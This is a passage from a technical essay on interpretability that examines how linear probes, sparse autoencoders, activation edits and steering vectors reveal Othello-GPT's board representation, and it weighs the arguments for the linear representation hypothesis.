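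However, the restriction to linear probes is partly a convention. An MLP does the same kind of computation as a two-layer probe without the softmax, so Othello-GPT could compute the colour of a disc from its owner and the turn in one MLP, with four hidden units for each square. Since one more matrix and non-linearity take the network so little computation, it is unclear why a feature should count as accessible before that step but not after it. Limiting the number of layers in the probe isn't a good criterion either because, as Pimentel and colleagues point out, a probe with one hidden layer can represent almost any function if the layer is wide enough.

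The amount of training data a probe needs is another possible measure of ease. Hewitt and Liang expected a probe to need fewer examples to learn a real pattern than to memorize random labels, and found this for part of speech but not for grammatical dependencies. A linear probe is a demanding test only if it has many more training examples than dimensions, since otherwise it can usually fit any labels.

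### A floor for the Othello board

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposed a scale for probe scores that doesn't depend on deciding which probes count as simple. It compares a probe's score with the score achievable from simple facts about the input (the floor) and from the whole input (the ceiling). The work is a preprint by a single independent researcher, so its numbers deserve some caution.

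For a numerical target $T$, let $O$ be the simple facts and $I$ the whole input. The floor and ceiling are the largest shares of the variation in $T$ that anyone could predict from each:

$$\rho_O^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad \rho_I^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}.$$

The headroom is the gap between them, $\rho_I^2 - \rho_O^2$. If a probe on the activations scores $R_H^2$, the share of the headroom it recovers is

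$$U_H = \frac{R_H^2 - \rho_O^2}{\rho_I^2 - \rho_O^2}.$$

A probe scores 0 at the floor, 1 at the ceiling, and below 0 if it is less accurate than a prediction from the simple facts alone.

Garg first tried this on small transformers that combine the results of simulated studies, where the floor and ceiling can be calculated exactly. On noisier data, a probe's raw score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe's share of the headroom between floor and ceiling rose slightly, from 78% to 82%. The lower raw score therefore did not indicate a worse representation, because the data had become less informative and the network was still extracting about the same share of the available information.

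For Othello, Garg replaced $R^2$ with accuracy and set the ceiling to 1, because the moves determine the board. The main floor uses whether anyone has played on a square, which player did, and how many moves ago. This amounts to the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. The floor is sensible because a single move or the starting position determines each disc's square and player, leaving only the flips, which are the hard part. If a probe beats this floor, the activation must make something about flips easier to extract than the record of placements does.

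Garg also tried two weaker floors. One uses only the move number and the square's position on the board. The other adds whether the square was among the last four moves, who played it, and how far it is from the latest move. The table gives the accuracies and the reported shares of the headroom, which Garg calculated before rounding.

| Labels | Floor | Floor accuracy | Non-linear probe | Linear probe | Headroom, non-linear | Headroom, linear |
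|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Move number and square | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 72% | 33% |
| Absolute | Plus recent moves | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 68% | 24% |
| Absolute | Plus placement | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 45% | −30% |
| Relative | Move number and square | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 96% | 96% |
| Relative | Plus recent moves | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 95% | 96% |
| Relative | Plus placement | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 92% | 92% |

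With absolute labels, the linear probe identifies disc colours less accurately than the placement floor, which is the accuracy of remembering who placed each disc and ignoring every flip. About 46% of the squares in Garg's sample are empty. If the probe classifies all of those correctly, its overall accuracy implies that it gets the colour right for only about 53% of discs, compared with 64% for the placement floor. With relative labels, the same calculation gives about 97% of discs, which is hard to explain unless the network has taken account of flips.

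The absolute probe's −30% slightly overstates how far it falls below the floor, because Garg used stronger methods for the floor than the linear probe. The 0.80 comes from gradient-boosted decision trees, a non-linear method, while a linear method on the same facts got 0.76. The linear probe's unrounded accuracy was 0.745, only 1 or 2 points below that linear method. Still, the probe's accuracy gives no evidence that it reads flips.

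I put less weight on the non-linear probe's 45% because Garg's probes had about 4,700 training positions per square, fewer than in the original work, and Garg describes their scores as lower bounds. Li and colleagues' two-layer probes reached about 98.3% with absolute labels. That would be roughly 91% of the headroom above a floor of 0.80, although the test games were different.

With Garg's small training sets, the linear probe with relative labels reached 98.6%, 1 point below the 99.6% it reached with much more data. The non-linear probe with absolute labels reached 89.2%, about 9 points below its accuracy with more data. This suggests that ownership takes less data to extract than colour does, but it isn't a clean test because the probes also differed in design.

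Garg's floors can also change how we interpret well-known results elsewhere. Researchers had reported that Llama-2 models represent the locations of places in New York City, with probe scores of 0.22 for a smaller model and 0.36 for a larger one. A baseline that used only short runs of letters from the place names scored 0.33. For a person's age, gender, education and economic status in role-played conversations, the wording alone gave accuracies of 0.92 to 0.98, about the same as the probes. Those conversations were written to reveal the attributes, so the scores can't show whether the model represents them.

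Choosing the floor still requires judgement. Including rules of thumb about flips would raise it, and every probe would then recover less of the headroom.

### Linear probes and exclusive or

The concern so far has been that the probe, rather than the network, computes the feature. With a linear probe trained on plenty of data, the network may also have made a feature linearly decodable without using it.

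Suppose a network stores two yes-or-no features, $a$ and $b$, along separate directions. A linear probe can read "both" and "at least one" by using different cut-offs on the same weighted sum. It can't read their exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of the features is true. The two cases where the XOR is true sit at opposite corners, as do the two where it is false, and the same arrangement prevents a linear probe from reading black and white in Othello-GPT. If a linear probe can read the XOR, the activation must have a further component that depends on both features together.

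Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, claimed that large language models make the XOR of arbitrary features linearly decodable, even where they have no obvious use for it. Marks (2024) thought this was very implausible and ran experiments to disprove it, but the results, reported in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, led Marks to agree with Shah. The experiments included tests of Llama-2-13B on statements about cities, with and without negation. Marks described the XORs as "clearly not useful for anything". Another researcher replied that this is hard to judge, since the XOR of a feature with the presence of "not" might be just what the model needs to handle negation.

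Other tests gave weaker evidence than the headline result. In the discussion under the post, one researcher reported that a similar test on another model got over 90% on each separate feature but at most 75% on the XOR. If the four combinations of the two features are equally common, a linear probe can reach 75% without any XOR component by answering "true" whenever at least one feature is true, which is wrong only when both are. The usual training loss doesn't push a probe towards that solution, but small imbalances in the data could. In Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, accuracy on the XOR reportedly exceeded 75% only in the last layer at one stage of training.

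Some of the probes were also trained on little data, with only 2,400 statements for activations of 5,120 numbers. When Marks shuffled the model's weights as a control, some held-out accuracies fell below 50%, which should rarely happen in a fair test. This was probably because the researchers had split a small, balanced data set in two. If statements about India happened to be mostly true in the training part, they had to be mostly false in the rest. Marks then reran the test on 10,000 inputs.

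Interference is a plausible explanation for at least some decodable XORs. One researcher in the discussion suggested that a model computes $a$ slightly differently when $b$ is present, because the two features share heads and neurons. We can see how this works in a single neuron. Let $a$ and $b$ each be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the neuron compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(pa + qb)$. Over the four possible inputs, its output is exactly

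$$c_0 + c_1 a + c_2 b + c_3\,ab, \qquad c_3 = \tfrac{1}{4}\bigl(|p+q| - |p-q|\bigr).$$

The product $ab$ is $-1$ when the features differ and $+1$ when they match, so it carries the XOR. Its coefficient $c_3$ is zero only if $p$ or $q$ is zero. In this simple case, any neuron that responds to both features adds some of their XOR to the residual stream. Other inputs can change the amount, and neurons can cancel each other out. But with thousands of neurons, a linear probe could plausibly find what is left.

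Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the strongest version of Shah's claim, that networks always make the XOR of two linearly represented features linearly decodable. A disc's colour is the XOR of its ownership and the turn (up to a relabelling). The network represents ownership linearly, and its position vectors probably supply a linear signal for the turn. If the claim held, the linear probes with absolute labels would have decoded colour well, but they did hardly better than chance.

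XORs can also mislead a probe for a simpler feature. If we train a probe for $a$ only on examples where $b$ is false, it might learn the XOR of $a$ and $b$ instead, because the two are identical on those examples. It would then give the wrong answer whenever $b$ is true. *Compressed Computation* (2025) suggests why this doesn't ruin probes more often. In a small network trained to compute the AND of pairs of features, a linear map could also read the XOR, but that map's largest weight was about 13, compared with 4 for the simple feature. Most probe training penalises large weights, so it would favour the simple feature.

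I don't think the interference that can make XORs decodable could also produce 99.6% accuracy on ownership across the whole Othello board. Ownership depends on a long chain of flips, which a stray product of two features wouldn't reproduce. The accuracy is therefore strong evidence that the network computes ownership. It is weaker evidence that the later layers use all of that information, which interventions can test.

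### Finding features without labels

Even a perfect probing method would only test the labels a researcher thought to try. Li and colleagues tried black and white, and they couldn't have learned from their linear probes to try "mine" and "yours" instead. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to avoid this limit. They learn a large set of directions from the activations alone, and researchers then look at what the directions correspond to.

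A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

where the $d_i$ are learned directions and the $f_i(x)$ are strengths that can't be negative. Training makes the approximation accurate while penalising the total of the strengths, so that only a few directions are active at once. The hope is that each direction will then match one feature the network really uses.

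This is hard to check in a language model because nobody has a list of the true features. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, therefore used board games. They trained more than 500 sparse autoencoders for each of two networks, Othello-GPT and a chess network, on activations after the sixth layer. Their list of known features had one entry for each type of piece on each square, 128 for Othello and 768 for chess.

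The table gives the best results for each method on two scores, both of which run from 0 to 1. Coverage is the average F1 score of the single learned direction that best detects each known feature. Board reconstruction uses the directions that identified a piece on a particular square with at least 95% precision on 1,000 games, and measures how well they together predict the occupied squares in 1,000 other games.

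| Method | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, random-weight network | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The autoencoders recovered most of the Othello board without labels, and they did far better on the trained networks than on random ones. But they mostly didn't find one direction per square. If a direction is active only when D4 and E4 both hold my discs, then D4 always holds my disc when it is active, but it is inactive on every board where only D4 does. Several such directions together can reconstruct D4 well even if none covers it alone, which would explain how coverage can be 0.52 when reconstruction is 0.95.

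The penalty on active directions probably contributes to this. With a separate direction for each disc, an average Othello board would require about 34 active directions. The autoencoder can describe the same board with fewer if its directions stand for common groups of discs. If the penalty does have this effect, the low coverage reflects the penalty more than how the network stores the board. A linear probe with the right labels finds a nearly perfect direction for each square, but the autoencoder's training does not specifically favor that direction.

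These experiments give some independent support to relative labels. Karvonen and colleagues found that the directions they could interpret usually tracked properties from the side of the player to move, such as "my king is pinned" rather than "the white king is pinned", although nobody had trained the autoencoders to use those labels. To keep the scoring simple, however, the researchers used only activations from just before White's moves, where the two kinds of label coincide, so the scores don't compare them. The scores also depend on a list of features that the researchers wrote, so a direction for a feature they hadn't thought of would not raise them, as they acknowledge.

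Other attempts on Othello have had mixed results. Robert Aizi reported in 2024 that a sparse autoencoder found only 9 of 180 board features. This count can't be compared directly with a coverage of 0.52, because coverage gives partial credit for imperfect matches, but it shows how much the result can depend on the autoencoder and the scoring method.

Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, trained their own Othello network and argued that sparse autoencoders reveal clearer features than linear probes. Over ten training runs of the autoencoders, they collected the directions that best predicted each square's state and saw distinct patterns at the edges and in the centre of the board. For the linear probes, they counted the MLP neurons whose weights pointed in a similar direction to the probe, and saw a more scattered pattern. The two patterns come from counting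 different things, so comparing them doesn't tell us which method is better at finding board features. The paper also doesn't report a coverage score.

Du and colleagues' most interesting candidate feature is what they call stability, meaning that no later move can flip a disc. Although nobody had trained the autoencoders to look for it, some directions predicted it well for particular squares, with AUROCs of up to 0.95 in the second layer. But the results varied between training runs, and they caution that these directions may track simpler things, such as discs on edges or in corners. Their figures make that quite likely, because one of the best directions in the second layer scored highest on a corner square, and most of its other high scores were on squares along one edge from that corner.

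## Changing the board inside the network

Probes and sparse autoencoders only read activations, so they can't show whether Othello-GPT uses the board it computes. For instance, Hazineh and colleagues trained a one-layer network whose activations contained a readable board, but the network didn't seem to use it.

Researchers test whether the network uses its board representation by editing the activation partway through a run to change one square, without changing the input moves. They then check whether the predicted moves are legal on the edited board or still fit the real one.

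### Editing by gradient descent

Li and colleagues made their edits through the two-layer probe. Given a partial game, the probe reads a board $B$ from the activation at the last position. The researchers pick a target board $B'$ that differs from $B$ on one square, and then change the activation until the probe reports $B'$. Each step of the change is

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x},$$

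where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss that measures how far the probe's output is from the target and $\alpha$ is the step size. When researchers train a probe, they hold the activations fixed and adjust the probe's weights. Here they hold the probe fixed and adjust the activation.

They repeat this through the network:

1. Run the network up to a chosen starting layer and edit the activation at the last position.
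2. Compute the next layer from the edited activation.
3. Edit the result with the probe for that layer, and carry on in the same way to the last layer.

The edit is repeated because a later layer can still use information about the original board that the edit did not touch. The loss covers only the square being changed, so the edit could accidentally disturb other squares. Li and colleagues tried adding a penalty for this, but it didn't clearly help.

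### Counting the errors

In the sample game from the official rules, Black opens on C4. The board then has black discs on C4, D4, E4 and D5 and a white disc on E5. White's legal moves are C3, C5 and E3. Suppose a researcher changes D4 from black to white inside the network. On the edited board, White can no longer play C3, because there is no black disc between C3 and E5. C5 and E3 are still legal, and B4, D6 and F4 become legal because each outflanks a black disc against the white disc on D4.

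Li and colleagues count the legal moves on the edited board, here five, and take that many of the network's most probable moves as its prediction. An error is either a predicted move that is illegal on the edited board or a legal move missing from the prediction. If the network's top five were B4, C3, C5, D6 and E3, it would have two errors, one for including C3 and one for leaving out F4. Errors always come in pairs because the lists of predicted and legal moves have the same length.

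The test set had 2,000 edits, half of which led to boards that legal play can't reach. The board in the example is also unreachable, because Black's opening move always leaves four black discs and one white disc. An edit changed the set of legal moves by only 2.12 squares on average. As a baseline, Li and colleagues scored the network's unedited predictions against the edited board.

| Edited boards | Average errors, no edit | Average errors, gradient edit |
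|---|---|---|
| Reachable by legal play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Since errors come in pairs, an average of 0.12 means that at most 6% of the edits left any error. The unreachable boards are the harder test because they can't have appeared in training, so the network must have applied something like the rules of Othello to the edited board.

These scores come from starting at layer 4, and the starting layer matters. The earliest layers don't yet hold a reliable board, and an edit near the end leaves too little computation for the network to respond to it. (An appendix to the paper instead calls layer 5 the best start and gives 0.22 errors for it, so the best layer is less certain than the overall effect.)

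Nanda was wary of the method because gradient descent can easily push activations far from any seen in a normal run. But he considered the result very strong evidence that the network used the board, since turning an edited board into legal moves takes non-trivial computation.

### Adding a fixed vector

Nanda's own edits were much simpler. Let $u$ be a vector of length 1 in the direction "mine rather than yours" for one square. He took the activation's coordinate along $u$, reversed its sign and multiplied it by a scale $k$:

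$$x' = x - (1+k)(u \cdot x)\,u.$$

With $k = 1$ the edit is a mirror image, and making it once, after layer 4, worked on the first game he tried. Later cases needed some tuning. He varied $k$ between 0 and 16, and in one game the edit only worked well when made after layer 3. Flipping two discs at once had a weaker and more fragile effect.

Newly legal moves also tended to remain less probable than moves that had been legal all along. Nanda argued that even raising a move's log-probability from −11 to −4 would be a major effect. That increase makes the move about 1,100 times as probable, though still only about a seventh as probable as an ordinary legal move at −2. He described these case studies as the weakest part of his investigation.

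Nanda and colleagues then tested a linear edit on 1,000 cases, with the same scoring as Li and colleagues. They added a multiple of a probe direction to the residual stream at each layer they edited:

$$x' = x + \alpha p.$$

Here $p$ is the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the push. Besides flipping discs, they tried erasing them by pushing towards "empty".

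| Edit | Average errors, flipping | Average errors, erasing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.72 | 2.73 |
| Gradient descent through the two-layer probe | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Adding a fixed vector | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The gap for flipping is only 10 pairs of errors in 1,000 cases, too small to call either method better. For erasing, the gap is 45 pairs, and the linear edit looks more accurate. Erasing is also a demanding test. Each move adds exactly one disc, so a board with a disc missing has too few discs for the length of the move list, yet the predictions still followed the edited board.

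If ownership is linear, Li and colleagues' edits through a non-linear probe for black and white probably worked so well because they pushed along the ownership direction with the right sign each time. To turn a disc black, an edit has to push towards "mine" or "yours" depending on whose turn it is. No fixed vector can do that, but the gradient of a two-layer probe can, because it depends on the activation, which also encodes the turn. In the four-unit probe described earlier, the gradient would push on the turn as well as on ownership, making the edit less clean than a linear one.

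### Later layers can undo an edit

In one example, Li and colleagues flipped the disc on C4 after layer 5, but after layer 6 the probe's output was again the original colour. They repeated the edit at each layer, and eventually the later layers stopped reversing it.

Nanda and colleagues also found that the predictions changed only when they edited enough layers. They suggest that information from before the edit may remain in the residual stream, where later layers can still use it. Another possibility is self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate for damage to earlier ones. Researchers have observed this in language models and call it the Hydra effect.

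Some repair is unsurprising given a transformer's architecture. Li and colleagues edited only the last position, so the earlier positions still held information from the real game. Attention heads in later layers can use that information to restore the original disc in the last position's representation.

Othello-GPT may be particularly prone to repair because Li and colleagues trained it with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and so encourages redundancy. Nanda noticed that the last MLP normally lowered the score of one move but lowered it less when he patched an earlier part of the network.

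The edits show that the later layers respond to these directions. But because the edits have to be repeated, they don't show that the network stores each square's state in one place, where a single edit would be enough.

Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time, which shows more about where the network uses the board. For each test, they took two possible next moves, A and B, in the same game. They ran the network on the game with A, edited the activation to represent the board after B, and compared the resulting scores for the following move with the scores when B was actually played. In their eight-layer network, the edits worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game.

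Edits in the last two layers had no visible effect, although linear probes read the board almost perfectly there. Hazineh and colleagues think the network has finished building the board by the middle layers and mostly bases its decisions on the board at that point. The board can stay in the residual stream after the network has stopped using it, which would explain why a probe can still read it. These comparisons cover only 50 games, but they fit Li and colleagues' finding that edits confined to the deepest layers fail.

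### The best direction for reading may be wrong for writing

A linear edit borrows a probe's direction and uses it to write. That can go wrong even if the probe is perfect and the network stores every feature linearly. Suppose a network stores two features along directions that are not at right angles, $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. An activation with strengths $f_1$ and $f_2$ is

$$x = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2.$$

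To increase $f_1$ alone, we have to add $d_1$. To read $f_1$ alone, we need a vector that ignores $d_2$, and $r = (1, -0.75)$ does this because $r \cdot d_1 = 1$ and $r \cdot d_2 = 0$. But $r$ is a poor choice for writing. Since

$$r \approx 1.56\,d_1 - 0.94\,d_2,$$

adding it raises the first feature by 1.56 and lowers the second by 0.94. The two directions coincide only if the features are orthogonal.

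Correlations between squares cause a related problem. If the discs on D4 and E4 often have the same owner, a probe for D4 may put some weight on the direction for E4, especially where the signal for D4 is noisy. This could improve the probe's accuracy on ordinary games, but pushing the activations along the probe's direction would then change the network's representation of E4 too. Training doesn't penalise this because it only rewards correct readings.

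In Othello-GPT neither problem seems severe, since adding the probe directions gave an average of only 0.10 errors. Nanda also had some evidence that his probe hadn't picked up other features computed from the board. He trained it on activations after layer 6, when layers 5 and 6 had already used the board for further computation, and its directions still worked for edits after layer 4. However, tuning $\alpha$ can hide moderate differences between the directions for reading and writing, so low error rates don't prove that they are the same.

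### Edits that work through an unused pathway

An edit can also produce the expected output without changing the feature that the network uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this happens when researchers patch a single direction. Such a patch replaces the activation's coordinate along that direction with its value from a run on another input. The patch can change the output only if the two inputs differ along the direction and later computation responds to it. But the patched direction can combine two others, one that supplies the difference between the inputs and one that later computation responds to.

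Their smallest example is a network with one input $x$ and three hidden units, which computes

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The output $y$ always equals $x$, and the information travels through $h_3$. The unit $h_1$ also holds $x$, but nothing reads it. The unit $h_2$ can affect the output, but it is zero for every input. If we run the network on 1 and patch in the value from a run on 5 along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This is the correct output for 5, so the patched direction can look like the place where the network stores its input, even though the patch left $h_3$ unchanged.

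Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model. The model reads sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a book to", and should continue with "Mary". Earlier work on how the model tracks which name came first had found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used gradient descent to search that MLP for a direction that would make the model prefer the wrong name, and did the same for the residual stream after layer 8.

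The table shows the average share of the model's preference for the right name that each patch removed. A value above 100% means the patch reversed the preference.

| Patch | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its unread part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

For the MLP, the learned direction removed nearly half of the preference, although patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened it. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers deleted the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix ignores. That part can't affect the output by itself, so the effect must have come from combining it with a normally inactive direction. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. (No part of the residual stream is invisible to every later component, so there they removed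 what the three main name-copying heads can't read.)

They also computed the direction to which those three heads are most sensitive. Its cosine similarity with the learned direction in the residual stream was 0.78, whereas unrelated directions would have a similarity of about 0.03. Patching along the heads' direction removed 111.5% of the preference, compared with 140.7% for the learned direction, perhaps because other heads also respond to the learned direction. Even in this successful case, the direction these heads use was similar but not identical to the most effective direction for an edit.

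The same problem affects attempts to locate facts. In a larger GPT-2 model, Makelov and colleagues found directions that changed the city the model gave for a landmark, but the effect again disappeared when they removed the part of each direction that the rest of the network doesn't read. This could explain why researchers had earlier been able to edit a fact by changing the weights of layers that didn't seem to store it.

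There are two reasons to trust the Othello edits more. First, they change the residual stream itself, so the real signal can't bypass the edit at the edited position. Second, the probes were trained to predict the board, whereas Makelov and colleagues' search rewarded any direction that changed the output. A direction along which activations never vary can't improve a probe's predictions, so training doesn't favor including it.

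Whether a direction counts as real or illusory can depend on the choice of coordinates. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the three hidden units in their small example would make the supposedly illusory direction the real one. In an actual transformer, the equivalent rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP's hidden units and the residual stream, so the label "illusory" is harder to dismiss as an artifact of the coordinates.

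### Steering vectors work better on some inputs than others

Researchers change the behaviour of language models in much the same way as Nanda and colleagues changed the board. They add a learned vector, called a steering vector, to the residual stream to make a model more truthful, for example, or more likely to refuse requests. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied a common type of steering vector in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Vectors of this type have the intended effect on average for many behaviours, but on some inputs they have no effect or the opposite effect.

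A researcher builds such a vector by collecting pairs of activations, one with the behaviour and one without, and averaging the differences. Braun found that steering was more reliable when those differences pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations were well separated along the resulting vector. We would expect this if one fixed vector approximates some behaviours well and others poorly. Braun concludes that the behaviours that are steered unreliably often have non-linear representations. That is plausible, but the differences would also disagree if a set of questions mixed several linear features.

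Braun also built vectors from seven types of prompt. For the same behaviour, these vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. A successful edit therefore doesn't identify a unique direction for a feature, since several vectors may each have enough of the right component.

The Othello results are much more consistent, since at most 5% of the linear flips can have left any error. However, a square's owner has an exact definition, and the linear probe separates "mine" from "yours" almost perfectly. Both conditions are favourable by Braun's criteria, but a trait such as truthfulness may not meet them.

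### With a flexible enough map, almost any algorithm fits

The most general objection to edits as evidence concerns causal abstraction, a formal account of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. An algorithm computes intermediate values, such as the owner of each disc. Researchers choose an invertible map $\phi$ that turns a network's activation $h$ into new coordinates, and they assign some of them to an intermediate value. They replace those coordinates with the ones from another input and map the result back with $\phi^{-1}$. The algorithm counts as a description of the network if replacing the intermediate value in the algorithm changes its output in the same way.

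Most researchers restrict $\phi$ to linear maps, but the definition doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some such restriction, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task, provided that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as lists of moves are;
- different inputs produce different activations at every layer;
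- at every layer, some activation would produce each possible output;
- the network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps;
- the network gives the right answers.

The second and third conditions suggest why this is possible. If an activation identifies the input, a sufficiently complicated map can compute the algorithm's intermediate value from it, whether or not the network does. After the replacement, the inverse map can produce an activation that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Pimentel and colleagues make a similar argument about probes, which read activations rather than edit them.

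The theorem only proves that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn some, using Pythia language models and the same kind of name-prediction task as Makelov and colleagues. Their non-linear maps achieved a perfect match on networks with random weights, which can't do the task at all. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the network gives the right answers. With linear maps, the match improved during training roughly as the model got better at the task, and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. But the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may also have learned part of the task.

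Generalisation is one possible safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues tested a non-linear map on names absent from its training data, it failed. They suggest that generalisation should be crucial to this kind of analysis, but offer no general rule for how complex a map may be. They also concede that some networks may violate their second and third conditions. The paper cites other researchers' replies to earlier criticisms of causal abstraction, but those replies came before the theorem, so they don't settle what it implies.

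This argument weakens the case that Li and colleagues' edits show Othello-GPT represents the board non-linearly. Edits made through a flexible map can succeed whether the network's representation is linear or non-linear, and a linear edit also succeeded in Othello-GPT.

The argument weakens Li and colleagues' claim that the network uses the board less. Sutter and colleagues trained their maps to produce the desired outputs, whereas Li and colleagues trained their probe only to report the state of each square. The probe's training included no information about legal moves, so it was not rewarded for steering the network towards the right answers. Li and colleagues' edits also worked on boards that no game can reach, which is a demanding test of generalisation.

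Nanda and colleagues' linear edit is even less able to produce the legal moves by itself. Once they had trained the probe, they could adjust only the size of the edit and the layers where they applied it. Those few settings can't encode the rules of Othello, so the later layers must have computed the legal moves from the edited board.

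## The arguments for expecting linear features

A linear probe can read the owner of a disc from Othello-GPT's activations, and adding a fixed vector to those activations can change the owner that the network represents. This evidence covers only one kind of feature in one small network, but researchers have also argued on general grounds that networks should store features linearly. Some argue from the architecture of transformers, others from the training objective, and others from the number of features that a linear code can hold. How well these arguments support the linear representation hypothesis depends on which version of it we mean.

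### What the hypothesis claims

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) credits the popularity of the term to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which claimed that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. The survey counted 2 new papers using the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith distinguished the strong claim that networks represent all features linearly from the weak claim that they represent some features linearly. He thought considerable evidence supported the weak claim but the strong one was much more speculative, because finding many linear features is little evidence that the rest are linear. In a later comment, he wrote that he should have been more confident in rejecting the strong feature hypothesis, the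 related claim that directions with specific functions can account for everything a network does.

The ownership of Othello discs is enough to establish the weak form, taken literally, and no counterexample could refute it. The strong form fails if there is a single exception, and Lee and colleagues list several, such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. Most researchers rely on an intermediate claim, that the features a network uses are usually linear, so linear tools are a sensible default. The general arguments matter most for this claim.

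"Linear" also has more than one meaning. Chris Olah's account in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) is based on addition and scaling: when several features are present their vectors add up, and a more intense feature contributes a longer vector. This allows a feature to have several dimensions. We can write the activation as

$$x = \sum_i D_i z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is a short list of numbers for feature $i$ and the matrix $D_i$ has one column for each of them. With one number per feature, this is the usual sum of directions. A day of the week could instead have two numbers, the coordinates of a point on a circle. As *one dimensional vs multi dimensional features* explains, Olah's "one-dimensional" describes the structure of the feature and has nothing to do with the length of the activation.

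A circle of weekdays is a counterexample to the claim that every feature has a single direction, but it can still be linear in Olah's sense. Linear probes can recover both coordinates of the circle, although no single linear score increases steadily all the way around it.

A sum of vectors also doesn't record which features belong together, a problem Wattenberg and Viégas discuss in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024). Suppose a network had one vector each for "mine", "yours", "D4" and "E4", and added up those that applied. The total would be the same whether D4 was mine and E4 yours or the reverse. Othello-GPT avoids this because each square has its own ownership direction, but a language model can't have a separate direction for every pairing of an object with a property.

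### The argument from architecture

The most common argument starts from how transformers read the residual stream:

1. Every attention head and MLP reads the stream through a matrix.
2. If many of these parts need the same feature, it is cheapest for the network to store the feature where a matrix can extract it.
3. Training favours cheap solutions.
4. So the features that many later parts use should be linear.

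Nanda considered linear codes natural because one linear map can extract any combination of the stored features. He and his co-authors later suggested that each neuron can easily pick out a different subset of these features, but they left a complete explanation to future work.

The layer 5 neuron that led Nanda to relative labels is a good example. On his fuller reading, it detects that C0 is empty, D1 holds an opponent's disc and E2 holds a disc of the player to move (his numbering starts from 0). These squares lie next to each other on a diagonal, so the neuron detects that C0 is a legal move. Let $e$, $t$ and $m$ be 1 when the three conditions hold and 0 when they don't. If the network stores each condition along its own direction, a single neuron can compute

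$$\mathrm{ReLU}(e + t + m - 2),$$

which is 1 when all three hold and 0 otherwise.

Many neurons could depend on the same square. In the official numbering, D4 is the middle or last square in 13 patterns of this kind, and longer runs of discs would add more. If the network stored the owner of D4 in a form like the exclusive or, no neuron could recover it with one weighted sum, and every detector for these patterns would have to decode it or rely on an earlier layer to do so.

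The claim about matrices is true by construction, but it doesn't imply that features must be linear. An MLP applies a non-linear function after its first matrix, and an attention head multiplies what it reads at one position by what it reads at another, so both can do more than a linear probe. Working out every disc's colour from its owner and the turn would take only 256 hidden units. Using up a layer is probably a more serious problem, because only later layers can use what a layer decodes. This would matter more in Othello-GPT, which has eight layers, than in a model with eighty.

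Once an MLP has decoded a feature, it can write the result back to the residual stream as a direction, which all later layers can read linearly. So the argument gives us reason to expect a feature to be linear only by the time many parts of the network use it. Earlier layers may hold the same information in a non-linear form.

The saving is also much smaller when only one group of neurons uses a feature. That group can decode the feature itself, and the network gains little by making it available to everything else. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* raises the related problem that a linear code can hold far more features than the next layer has neurons, so most features can't have a neuron of their own. The paper suggests that layers must therefore do more than extract features one by one. Nanda's neuron already does this by combining three features, but it still benefits from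 reading each one linearly.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that training favours economical solutions. Training rewards accurate predictions and only indirectly rewards economy, so a network with spare capacity may be under little pressure to simplify. Nanda thought that Othello-GPT probably had more parameters than it needed, whereas language models always have fewer than they could use. If so, language models should be under more pressure to represent features economically, but they also have many more features to store and may have to compromise more.

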